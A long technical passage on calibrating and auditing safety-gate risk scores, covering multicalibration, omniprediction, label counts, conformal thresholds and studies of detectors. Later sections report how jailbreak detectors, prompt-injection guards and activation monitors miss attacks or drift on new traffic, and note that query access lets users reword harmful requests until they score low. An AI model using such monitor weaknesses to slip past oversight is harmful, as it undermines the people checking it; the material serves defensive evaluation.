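Seeing the scores helps an auditor detect errors that cancel out. In an earlier example, half the requests in a language scored 0.002 although 1.2% were harmful, and the other half scored 0.018 although 0.8% were harmful. Across the whole language, 1% of requests are harmful whether the labels are real or simulated. An auditor who sees the scores can count the requests that are harmful and scored 0.002, which make up 0.6% of the language's requests with real labels and 0.1% with simulated ones. The auditor can't run this test if the operator logs only the gate's decisions.

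An auditor who can query the gate can use its scores on new inputs to find errors in its original scores. Suppose 1,000 requests in one language all score 0.05, and 50 are harmful. The auditor translates them into English and submits the translations, 100 of which score above 0.5. Of the requests behind those 100 translations, 40 are harmful, compared with 10 of the other 900. The test "harmful, and the translation scores above 0.5" outputs 1 for 40 requests with real labels but only about 5 with simulated ones. Without queries, the auditor would need another system that could identify the riskier requests.

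An auditor with access to the code might notice that the gate uses only the first 2,000 words of a request, and then test whether longer requests are harmful more often than their scores imply.

The timing of queries also affects what an auditor can test. Dwork and colleagues consider an auditor who can query the system only before seeing the cases, and who can keep only a fixed amount of notes. In the translation example, this auditor wouldn't yet know which requests to translate. They prove that a score passes all such tests if it passes a larger set of sample-access tests, which includes a version of each test for every possible set of notes. An operator who demonstrates the gate and then hands over a file of cases therefore gives much weaker access than one who allows queries throughout the audit.

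### How the tests match the other guarantees

When the auditor has no access to the scores, passing the tests corresponds to multiaccuracy, which requires the average score in each group to match the group's rate of harm. For a group G, the matching test outputs 1 if a request is in G and harmful. The test's average output then differs between real and simulated labels by the group's share of requests times the gap between its average score and its true rate of harm. If the allowed difference is ε = 0.001, the average score for a group that makes up 0.2% of requests could be off by 0.5.

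Conversely, any no-access test defines two groups of requests, those for which it outputs 1 if the label is "harmful" and those for which it outputs 1 if the label is "harmless". If the average score is right in both groups, the test can't tell real labels from simulated ones. With sample access, the auditor can also divide each group by score, so passing the tests corresponds to multicalibration.

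Gopalan and Hu's 2025 survey applies the same idea to ordinary calibration by giving the tests only the score and the label. A score is perfectly calibrated if no such test can distinguish real labels from simulated ones, and its ECE is the largest difference, over all such tests, in how often a test outputs 1 on real and simulated labels. The first section's classifier had an ECE of 0.071 and overestimated the risk at all three of its scores, so the best test outputs 1 when the label is harmless. It does so for 846 of the 1,000 requests with real labels and for an average of 775 with simulated ones, a difference of 71 in 1,000, or 0.071.

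Weaker tests give other measures of calibration error. Gopalan and Hu show that the difference measured by any of these tests equals E[w(p)(y − p)] for some weight w(p) between −1 and 1. Allowing every such weight gives ECE, allowing only weights that change gradually with p gives smooth calibration error, and allowing only weights that are 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it gives cutoff calibration error.

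The survey lists four things a measure of calibration should do: preserve calibration's benefits for decisions, be efficient to estimate, change little when the scores change little, and extend to more than two outcomes. No known measure does all four, so an auditor has to choose tests that suit the gate's decisions.

Decision calibration uses the decision-makers' own losses as the tests. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an instance of outcome indistinguishability in which the average loss must be the same for real and simulated outcomes. When the outcome is either harmful or harmless, this is the "no surprises" guarantee, and Gopalan and colleagues note that it corresponds to calibration on intervals of scores. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) calls this condition proper calibration, which is the same as cutoff calibration.

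### How large must the predictor be?

Dwork and colleagues prove that some predictor can pass at every level of access, and give an algorithm for building one. The algorithm searches for a test that distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones, shifts the scores to remove the difference, and repeats. As with multicalibration, each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the algorithm stops after at most about 1/ε² rounds.

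The final predictor has to run the tests that led to its corrections. If each test takes s basic operations, a predictor of size at most a constant times s/ε² is enough for sample access. This size does not depend on how complicated the real causes of harm are.

Queries make the predictor much larger, because the tests now use the predictor itself. During construction, each test queries the current version, so the next version contains up to q copies of the current one if a test makes q queries. After about 1/ε² rounds, the size is

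s · q^{O(1/ε²)}.

If the hidden constants are 1 and ε = 0.1, sample access needs a predictor about 100 times as large as a test. With two queries per test, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For code access, the bound is d raised to the power 2^{O(1/ε²)}, where d is the number of bits that describe a case.

### Why auditors need queries

Some of this growth is probably unavoidable. The main hardness proof uses the problem of counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Researchers believe that counting cliques of k points in a network of n points takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to k. If so, there are tests that take only about n³ steps and n queries, but any predictor that passes them with ε = 1/(100k) needs time that also grows like n to a power proportional to k. For large k, the predictor must therefore be far slower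 than the tests.

Tests that take little compute can be this demanding because the auditor can use the predictor's answers to easier problems to check its answers to harder ones. The auditor first checks the predictor's answers about cliques of three points, which are easy to count. If those are right, the auditor can use them to check the answers about cliques of four points, then five, and so on. A predictor that passes every test must therefore solve the hardest problem in the series, even though no single test solves it.

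A second proof relies only on the weaker assumption that some problems solvable with limited memory can't be solved quickly, even by randomized algorithms. However, it requires a much smaller tolerance, and its outcomes may take exponential time to generate.

Discussing risk scores in American courts, Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should have at least query access. They argue that, with the same computing budget, an auditor who can query the system can run much stronger tests than one who sees only past predictions. The argument also applies to safety gates, but the proofs use artificial cases, so they don't show how often queries would expose an error in a real gate.

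Query access also carries a risk, because anyone who can see the score of any request can reword a harmful one until it scores low. An operator therefore has good reason to restrict query access to vetted auditors.

### One score for many operators

Several operators with different losses may use the same score. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced a guarantee for this situation. Fix a set of losses and a set of rival rules, such as "flag every request in language A". An omnipredictor is a score that, for every loss ℓ in the set, does at least as well as the best rival rule for that loss, apart from a small tolerance:

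E[ℓ(κ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over rules c of E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε.

Here κ(p) is the best action if p is the true probability. Operators can all use the same score with different thresholds, and none would do much better by training one of the rival rules for their own losses. According to *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), training a score that works for all such losses need not take much more data than training one for a single loss.

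The first constructions relied on multicalibration. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more direct argument. When outcomes are simulated from p, p is their true probability, so no rule can beat acting on p. If the gate's loss and a rival rule's loss both stay about the same when real outcomes replace simulated ones, the rival can't do much better than the gate on real outcomes.

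The two-language gate is an example of how this can fail. With τ = 0.01, it allows all 20,000 requests, while the rival rule flags only those in language A.

| Rule | Loss with simulated outcomes | Loss with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: allow everything | 15,840 | 15,840 |
| Rival: flag language A | 17,840 | 10,840 |

The rival's loss is 2,000 higher than the gate's with simulated outcomes but 5,000 lower with real ones. The gate's loss is exactly as predicted, so "no surprises" holds. The scores give the wrong prediction for the rival's loss, and an auditor who checks only the gate's loss would miss this error.

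The 2022 paper therefore splits the requirement into two parts. The gate's loss must match its forecast, which follows from calibration, and each rival's loss must also match its forecast, which is a form of multiaccuracy. For rival rules that give yes-or-no answers, overall calibration plus multiaccuracy is enough for every bounded loss. This combination, called calibrated multiaccuracy, is weaker than multicalibration because it doesn't cover rules that use both the group and the score.

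Calibrated multiaccuracy also takes less computation to achieve than multicalibration. The algorithms for both repeatedly search for a rule correlated with the remaining errors. If the search always finds a correlation of at least σ when there is a large enough error to correct, calibrated multiaccuracy takes on the order of 1/σ² searches. The multicalibration algorithm used for comparison takes on the order of 1/(α²σ⁴), where α is the tolerance. With α and σ both at 0.1 and constants ignored, that is 100 searches instead of a million. These figures are upper bounds for known methods, not proven minimums. In preliminary experiments, a calibrated, multiaccurate score matched or beat linear models trained separately for each of several common losses.

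An omnipredictor can still give badly wrong forecasts. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor's average score need not match the overall rate of harm. In a version of the paper's example, each request has ten yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and a request is harmful if it has an odd number of the features. Any rule that reads fewer than ten features does no better than treating all requests alike. A score of 1 for harmful requests and 0.5 for harmless ones is therefore an omnipredictor relative to those rules. The average score is 0.75, although only half the requests are harmful. With τ = 0.1, the gate flags every request, and the operator expects a quarter of the flags to be false alarms, but half of them are.

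Requiring indistinguishability as well as low losses rules this out. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if the difference between each rival's loss and the gate's is almost the same for real and simulated outcomes, calibrated multiaccuracy must hold in the form that those losses require. The proof needs an action whose loss doesn't depend on the outcome, and the rivals must include rules that always take the same action. Perfect human review at a fixed loss of 2 is such an action. Sending everything to review has the same loss for real and simulated outcomes, so if the difference between that loss and the gate's changes from real to simulated outcomes, the change must come from the gate's loss.

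### What the tests cannot find

A score can pass every test in a set and still be uninformative. In the ten-feature example, a constant score of 0.5 passes every test that uses at most nine features, because half the requests are harmful in any group such a test can pick out. Showing the auditor the scores doesn't help, since they are all the same. Yet a rule that uses all ten features would classify every request correctly. The earlier score, which was calibrated within both languages and both topics but wrong for all four combinations, has the same structure with two features.

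Gopalan and Hu point out that a large error can mean either that outcomes are truly random or that they follow a rule too complex for the model. The constant score's average squared error of 0.25 could therefore have either explanation, and an auditor who can't find such a rule can't tell which is correct.

More powerful tests do not always help. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, prove that for any yes-or-no outcome, some predictor of size s passes every no-access test of size up to s¹⁰⁰ with ε = 0.1. Such a predictor can be very far from the truth and still pass an audit much more complex than itself. The result shows only what is possible in principle, because for cases described by n bits, the only general limit on s is n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰.

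If an operator adds new information to each case, such as the account's history, tests that use it may reveal errors that the old tests missed. Dwork and colleagues show that the construction can then continue from the current scores. Each test that finds a large enough error leads to a correction that brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so only a limited number of these corrections are possible.

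## How many labelled cases does each guarantee need?

An operator can use labelled cases to check an existing score, repair it or learn a new one, and these tasks can need very different amounts of data. Learning a score with an ECE of at most ε takes only about 1/ε² cases, because the score can be a constant equal to the average rate of harm, and estimating an average to within ε takes about that many. Checking an existing score's ECE is harder, because no finite number of cases is enough for every continuous score.

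Even if a calibrated score can be learned from few labelled cases, a useful one may need many more. A constant score achieves decision calibration trivially, so Tang and colleagues prove their lower bound for checking decision calibration rather than achieving it.

Rossellini and colleagues describe a procedure that trains a model on half of the labelled cases and estimates its cutoff calibration error on the other half. The operator keeps the model if the estimate is below the tolerance by a large enough margin, and otherwise uses a constant score. The resulting score meets the tolerance with high probability, however bad the model is. But with a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the required margin is larger than the tolerance unless there are about ten million labelled cases, so an operator with fewer always uses the constant score.

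The table leaves out constant factors and most logarithms. K is the number of actions, C the number of classes, g the number of groups, T the number of tests and m the number of different values the score can take. The VC dimension of the groups, d, is the largest number of requests they can divide in every possible way.

| Guarantee | Task | Cases needed | At ε = 0.01 | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
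| ECE | Learn | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | A constant score is acceptable |
| ECE | Check | m/ε² | m × 10⁴ | The score takes only m values |
| Cutoff calibration | Check, or repair with isotonic regression | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | The cases did not train the model |
| Decision calibration | Check | K³C²/ε² | K³C² × 10⁴ | There is a fixed list of classes |
| Outcome indistinguishability | Learn | log T/ε² | log T × 10⁴ | Tests see the request, score and label |
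| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Learn | 1/ε^(5/2) | 10⁵ | Scores can be random |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Learn | 1/ε^(8/3) | 2 × 10⁵ | Each request has a fixed score |
| Multicalibration | Learn | 2^g/ε² | 2^g × 10⁴ | The set of groups is fixed |
| Multicalibration | Learn | 1/ε³ | 10⁶ | The number of groups can grow as a power of 1/ε |
| Multicalibration | Check | (d + m)/ε² | (d + m) × 10⁴ | Computing time is unlimited |
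| Multicalibration of a quantile and conditional value at risk | Learn | 1/ε⁴ | 10⁸ | Outcomes meet regularity conditions |
| Multicalibration of mean, variance and skewness | Learn | 1/ε⁵ | 10¹⁰ | Outcomes meet regularity conditions |

All these rates are for the worst case, so an easier source of data may need far fewer labels.

### Why multicalibration needs more data

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) proves that about 1/ε³ labelled cases are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration when the number of groups can grow as a power of 1/ε. About 1/ε² are enough for plain calibration or for a fixed set of groups. At ε = 0.01, these come to 10⁶ and 10⁴ cases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

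With a fixed set of groups, the operator can divide requests into cells by the groups they belong to, and score each request with its cell's average rate of harm. Six overlapping groups make at most 64 cells, which would take about 640,000 labelled cases at ε = 0.01. This score can't distinguish requests in the same cell, so it shares the weakness of a constant score.

The proof that multicalibration can need 1/ε³ cases starts with about 1/ε equally common types of request. The rate of harm rises from one type to the next, and a hidden pattern shifts these rates up or down by about ε. If several types share a score, that score is too high for the types below some point in this order and too low for those above it.

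The proof then constructs a small collection of groups that can detect any such split. If a score is calibrated within all of them, errors on different types can't cancel out, so the score must be close enough to the true rate for most types to reveal the hidden pattern. Detecting a shift of ε in one type takes about 1/ε² cases of that type, and there are about 1/ε types, so the total is about 1/ε³. At ε = 0.01, that is about 100 types with about 10,000 cases each.

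About 1/ε³ cases are also enough. With n cases, a score with K possible values has a rounding error of about 1/K and a sampling error of about √(K/n). Setting K to 1/ε and n to 1/ε³ makes both errors about ε. Earlier methods had much weaker guarantees. Converted to the same error measure, the bound for the original correction algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is about 1/ε⁷ cases, or 10¹⁴ at ε = 0.01.

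The error measure weights each group by its share of requests, so, like the cutoff error, it can be low even when a small group has large errors. To limit the average gap to 0.01 within a group that makes up 1% of requests, the operator needs ε = 0.0001, which makes 1/ε³ equal to 10¹².

### Fixed scores and large collections of groups

The method that first reached 1/ε³ produces random scores, so the same request can get a different score each time. A user could resubmit a harmful request until it scored below τ. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that fixed scores can achieve the same rate.

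Drawing one random score for each request and reusing it whenever the request recurs can break calibration. Suppose there are only two possible requests, equally common, one harmless and one harmful. The harmless one scores 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. The harmful one has these probabilities reversed. A score redrawn each time is perfectly calibrated, but fixing each request's score at either 1/3 or 2/3 gives an ECE of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth solve this by using labels to narrow the range of allowed scores for requests that recur often.

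Calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines overall calibration with correct group averages, is a weaker guarantee and needs fewer cases. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, prove that it takes about 1/ε^(5/2) cases with random scores, and about 1/ε^(8/3) with fixed scores if the number of groups grows as a power of 1/ε. The method for random scores rounds each score up or down at random without changing its average. With m well-chosen values, rounding causes a calibration error of about 1/m² instead of 1/m, so the score needs only about 1/√ε values.

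Methods that go through the groups one by one are impractical when the collection contains, for example, every small decision tree over a request's features. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) studies methods that instead use a standard learning procedure to search for groups with large errors. These methods need about d/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for methods that can list the groups. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹⁰ cases instead of about 10⁸.

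Okoroafor also proves that checking multicalibration can take more computation than learning it. For some collections of groups, an efficient algorithm can learn a multicalibrated score, but even approximating a given score's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in general. An auditor who receives a finished score could therefore face a harder computation than the developer who trained it.

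### Tail measures

Some gates need to predict how severe a harm could be as well as how likely it is. A payment system might predict the loss that only 5% of similar transactions exceed, which is a quantile. It might also predict the average loss in that worst 5%, called the conditional value at risk.

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, August 2026) extended the multicalibration result to linked properties like these. Predicting each property separately can fail. Suppose one group of transactions always loses $1 and an equally large group always loses $2. The variance is zero within each group but 0.25 across both, so no score for variance alone can be right both within each group and overall. Predicting the mean as well separates the groups and removes the conflict.

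Calibrating k linked properties together takes about 1/ε^(k+2) labelled cases. Each property needs about 1/ε possible values, which makes about 1/ε^k combinations, and each combination needs about 1/ε² cases. A quantile and its conditional value at risk are two linked properties, so calibrating them together takes about 1/ε⁴ cases. An operator with few labelled cases may do better to define a yes-or-no outcome, such as a loss above $1,000.

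### Choosing fewer tests

Noarov and Roth's result on outcome indistinguishability helps explain the gap between 1/ε² and 1/ε³. They prove that learning a fixed score that passes T tests takes about (log T)/ε² cases. ECE adds up the absolute errors at each score value, so ruling out a large ECE takes a separate test for every pattern of positive and negative errors. With about 1/ε score values, there are about 2^(1/ε) patterns, so log T is proportional to 1/ε and the number of cases grows as 1/ε³.

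A gate that only compares scores with thresholds needs far fewer tests. Scores rounded to hundredths have about 5,000 possible intervals, so twenty groups give about 100,000 tests. At ε = 0.01, these tests need ln(100,000)/ε², or about 115,000, labelled cases, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10⁶ for full multicalibration. Passing the tests limits the cutoff calibration error within each group, which is the condition Tax and colleagues use for MCGrad.

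If there are infinitely many tests, log T is infinite. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) replaces it with the fat-shattering dimension for tests that use only the request and its label. The number of cases needed is this dimension times a power of 1/ε. The dimension is the largest number of requests on which the tests can produce every pattern of high and low values by a clear margin. If the distribution of requests is known, the number of cases depends instead on how many representative tests are needed to approximate all the others.

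The paper presents outcome indistinguishability as a way to use scarce data. Its example is a self-driving car whose image classifier has a 1% error rate. If serious obstructions appear in fewer than 1% of images, the classifier could miss all of them. A developer without enough data to reduce every kind of error can choose tests that focus on serious obstructions and ignore leaves on the road.

### The arithmetic for rare harms

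For a gate with τ = 0.01, an overall tolerance of ε = 0.01 is far too loose when harm is rare, since even a score of zero for every request can meet it. A more useful target is the rate of harm among requests with scores near τ. Suppose this rate is about 1%, and the operator wants to estimate it to within 0.25 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number of labels needed in that score band is

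n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0025² ≈ 6,100.

Estimating any low rate of harmful cases to within a quarter of its value takes about 61 harmful cases, so a rate of 0.1% would need about 61,000 labelled cases.

If the band holds 1% of traffic, the operator would have to label about 610,000 uniformly sampled requests to get 6,100 in the band. Sampling by score avoids this, because the system can score every request and send only those in the band to reviewers. One reviewer labelling 700 requests a day would need about nine days for 6,100 requests and about 870 days for 610,000.

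An error of 0.25 percentage points in 1% of traffic adds only 0.000025 to the ECE. With ε = 0.000025, the worst-case rate of 1/ε² is 1.6 billion, far more than even the uniform sample. That rate allows for outcomes as unpredictable as coin flips, whereas only one request in 10,000 here is both in the band and harmful.

Twenty separate groups need about 122,000 labels in the band, or 6,100 each. The operator can often use fewer by first checking which groups are clearly above or below τ. If 299 randomly chosen requests from a group include no harmful ones, the operator can be 95% confident that the group's rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 5%, about 15 of 300 would be harmful, enough to show that the rate is above 1%. Only groups with rates close to τ need thousands of labels, and a wrong decision about those groups adds the least loss per request.

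### Labels for requests the gate lets through

If reviewers label only flagged requests, the operator can measure false alarms but not misses. The operator also can't tell whether a threshold lower than τ would be better, because requests that score below τ have no labels. If the operator raises τ from 0.01 to 0.02, new requests that score between those values no longer get labels, so the operator can't check whether the change is still a good one. A gate that allows, reviews or refuses requests may send reviewers only the middle range of scores, in which case nobody measures false alarms among automatic refusals either.

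The operator therefore needs to audit a random sample of the requests that pass. The sample can draw more heavily on requests near the threshold, as long as the operator knows each request's chance of selection. Suppose a gate with τ = 0.01 lets 990,000 requests through, and an audit gives these results.

| Score | Requests | Audited | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | 980,000 | 4,900 | 1 | 200 |
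| 0.005 to 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 80 |

Each audited request scoring below 0.005 represents 200 requests, and each one scoring above it represents two, so the gate missed an estimated 280 harmful requests. Without these weights, applying the overall audit rate of 41 in 9,900 to all 990,000 requests would give 4,100.

The estimate for the lowest scores is very uncertain, because finding one harmful request among 4,900 is consistent with anything from about 5 to 1,100 in the whole range. The operator should still audit this range, even though almost every label will be "harmless", because it contains the gate's most confident misses. User complaints can also reveal misses, but they can't show how common misses are, because they include only those that somebody noticed and reported.

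### Errors in the labels

Reviewers' mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose they label 1% of harmless requests harmful and 10% of harmful requests harmless. If the true rate of harm in a score band is 0.1%, they will label

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%

of the requests harmful. After recalibration on these labels, a gate with τ = 0.01 would flag the whole band, although the true rate is a tenth of the threshold. Collecting more labels would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

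An operator who knows the reviewers' error rates can correct for them. If reviewers label a fraction s of requests harmful, and a and b are their error rates on harmless and harmful requests, the true rate is

r = (s − a) / (1 − a − b).

The corrected rate is very sensitive to a. With a true rate of 1% and the same error rates, reviewers would label 1.89% of requests harmful. If the operator knew only that a was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Estimating a to within 0.25 percentage points would take about 6,100 harmless requests with reliable labels.

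Having an expert recheck every request labelled harmful is often cheaper. In a sample of 6,100 requests with a true rate of 1%, reviewers would label about 115 harmful, and about 60 of those labels would be wrong. After the expert corrected them, the only remaining errors would be the roughly six harmful requests that the reviewers missed, and the estimated rate would be 0.9%. The operator can measure how often reviewers miss harm by adding known harmful examples to their queue.

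Reviewers' error rates can also differ between groups. Suppose 0.5% of requests are harmful in each of two languages, and reviewers miss a tenth of them in both. Suppose they also label 0.2% of harmless requests as harmful in language A and 2% in language B. The measured rates of harmful requests are then about 0.65% and 2.4%. A gate with τ = 0.01 that uses scores multicalibrated on these labels would treat the languages differently, although their true rates are the same.

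Reviewers should label audit cases without seeing the gate score. If they tend to agree with the score when unsure, their labels will make it look better calibrated than it is.

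## Does the guarantee hold on live traffic?

An operator can set a threshold without treating the score as a probability. The operator picks the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and uses labelled harmless cases to find a threshold that keeps false alarms within that rate. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so this works even if the scores are badly calibrated.

The standard method is conformal calibration. It takes n harmless cases that played no part in training the gate. For a new case with score s, it computes

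u = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and flags the case if u ≤ α.

Suppose n = 19 and α = 0.1, and the three highest calibration scores are 0.81, 0.44 and 0.40. If a new request scores 0.50, one calibration score is at least as high, so u = 2/20 = 0.10 and the gate flags the request. If it scores 0.42, two are at least as high, so u = 3/20 = 0.15 and the gate lets it through. The gate therefore flags any request that scores above 0.44, the second-highest calibration score.

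If the new request is harmless and comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The gate flags it only if it ranks first or second, which has probability 2/20, or 10%. In general, the gate flags the top k ranks, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, so

Pr(flag | harmless) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Tied scores can only lower this probability. The proof works for any distribution of scores, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that they come from the same source, so their order carries no information.

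The smallest possible u is 1/(n + 1), so with α = 0.01 and fewer than 99 calibration cases, the gate never flags anything. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With exactly 99 cases, about one sample in seven gives a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 2%.

An operator who wants confidence in one particular threshold needs more data. If the threshold is the highest of m harmless scores, its false-alarm rate exceeds α only if none of those scores is in the top fraction α for harmless traffic, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that keeping this probability below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases for α = 5% and 299 for α = 1%.

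### What a false-alarm limit leaves out

Conformal calibration does not limit misses. A gate that gave every request a random score would meet a 1% false-alarm limit and miss 99% of harmful requests. An operator could limit the miss rate by applying the same rule to harmful calibration cases, but the guarantee would cover only new harmful cases that resemble those.

The value u is not a probability of harm. Suppose a gate flags 1% of harmless requests and 80% of harmful ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, 45% of its flags are correct, but if 0.1% are harmful, only 7% are. The limit α doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm might do better with far more false alarms than a 1% limit allows.

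The limit applies to harmless traffic as a whole. A gate could meet a 1% limit while flagging 10% of harmless requests in a language that makes up a tenth of harmless traffic, if it flagged none in other languages. Limiting the rate in each language requires a separate calibration set for each one.

### Conformal calibration on emails

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in *ConformalGuard* on 39,935 public emails, with phishing and spam as the bad outcome. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to score the emails, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to state a probability. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, they compared thresholds chosen in the usual way on validation data with conformal thresholds calculated from 2,000 legitimate emails.

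| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, usual | False alarms, conformal | Caught, usual | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds all met the limit, but GPT-4o's threshold caused a large rise in misses. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so the available thresholds jumped from too lenient to far too strict. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression did not help with either large model, because neither method can separate tied scores. Averaging three GPT-4o runs per email gave 105 distinct scores, and the conformal threshold then caught 73.2% of bad emails with 0.5% false alarms.

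The usual threshold for Claude gave four times the permitted false alarms, which is too many to be bad luck. If the true false-alarm rate were 4%, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would have been above the threshold, but the limit allowed only 17. The usual method may have handled ties badly, or the validation and test emails may have differed. A more careful version of the method might therefore have closed much of the gap.

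### Certified deferral

When a gate accepts some of a model's answers and defers the rest to a person, the operator may want to limit the error rate among the accepted ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) does this with the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of the n accepted calibration answers are wrong, the bound is the highest error rate that would give a 5% chance of k or fewer errors.

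With 5 errors in 100 accepted answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 10.2%. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that the best-looking one did well by luck, so Shen divides the allowed 5% chance of a bound failing among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the bound rises to about 14.4%. The procedure chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit, or defers every question if there is none.

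Shen tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question set had 200 calibration questions. Each model output a confidence score as a whole number out of 100. With a 20% error limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a certificate.

| Model and questions | Answers accepted | Errors among them |
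|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model earned a certificate with a 10% error limit. One reason is that the calibration set was small. With 20 candidate thresholds, even a model that made no errors would need 57 accepted answers to earn one. Another reason is that stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 47% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

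Recalibration could not qualify Qwen2.5-3B for a certificate on the science questions. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.015, one of the lowest in the study. But the model got a quarter of the questions wrong, and Platt scaling doesn't change which answers it is most confident about.

The number of cases needed for a certificate depends mostly on how close the true error rate is to the limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate that with a 10% limit and a true error rate of 5%, 179 accepted cases give an 80% chance of a certificate. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 cases in each group, or 13,407 in each if the true error rate is 9%.

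### Thresholds that fail on new data

Conformal limits and certificates, like the other calibration guarantees, assume that live cases resemble the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues give a bound for when they don't. If the two sources of harmless cases differ by at most ε in the probability of any event, a false-alarm limit of α rises to at most α + ε. A change in 5% of harmless traffic could therefore raise a 1% false-alarm rate to 6%. The rate rose less in their tests, reaching 2.1% when they calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another.

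*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports larger failures in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers tested five detectors on each of four open models, setting each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs flagged more than 5%, and one flagged 28.6%.

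With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. When the researchers calibrated one detector on an equally small sample of real users' prompts, its false-alarm rate was lower, so the main problem was the kind of prompt rather than the number. WildChat consists of recorded prompts with automatic labels, so the rates on a particular live service could differ.

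In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guard that compares an AI email assistant's replies with the emails it has read, to catch hidden instructions that the assistant passes on. The guard's threshold was just above the fourth-highest score among 192 harmless replies. Because of ties, the guard flagged none of them. Of 192 new harmless replies from each model, it flagged 15 (7.8%) from GPT-6 Luna and 69 (35.9%) from GPT-6.1 Sol. It caught only one of the 19 Luna replies that passed on working instructions.

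The 192 calibration replies came from 24 request templates, so they were not independent. If they had been, a threshold that flagged none of them would have an actual false-alarm rate below 1.6%, with 95% confidence. Treating the 24 templates as the independent cases raises that limit to 11.7%, which is consistent with Luna's result but not Sol's. The new replies used different templates and source formats, and Xiao could not separate the effects of the two changes.

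Gao reports a similar failure for monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations. Some of the material the agent read during its tasks contained hidden instructions, and the monitors had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate. On 75 new harmless cases, the three main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Rates this high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the new cases resembled the old ones.

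The result also depends on what counts as one case. Gao's cases each covered ten attempts at a task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. A monitor that flags 5% of safe attempts would flag 40% of such cases if the attempts were independent. An operator who counts false alarms per task should therefore calibrate on whole tasks. On a second benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

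### An average can hold while its parts do not

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for detecting when an agent is helping with cyberattacks. They set its thresholds to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions. It flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions, so the limit appeared to hold overall, but the rates for individual sources varied much more.

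| Source of sessions | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attack campaign | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 19.3% | 89.8% |
| All test sessions | 5.4% | 94.1% |

The overall rate held because the test set contained the same mix of sources as the validation set. An operator with traffic like Handshake's would get almost twice the intended rate. The Gray Swan figure is uncertain, with a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

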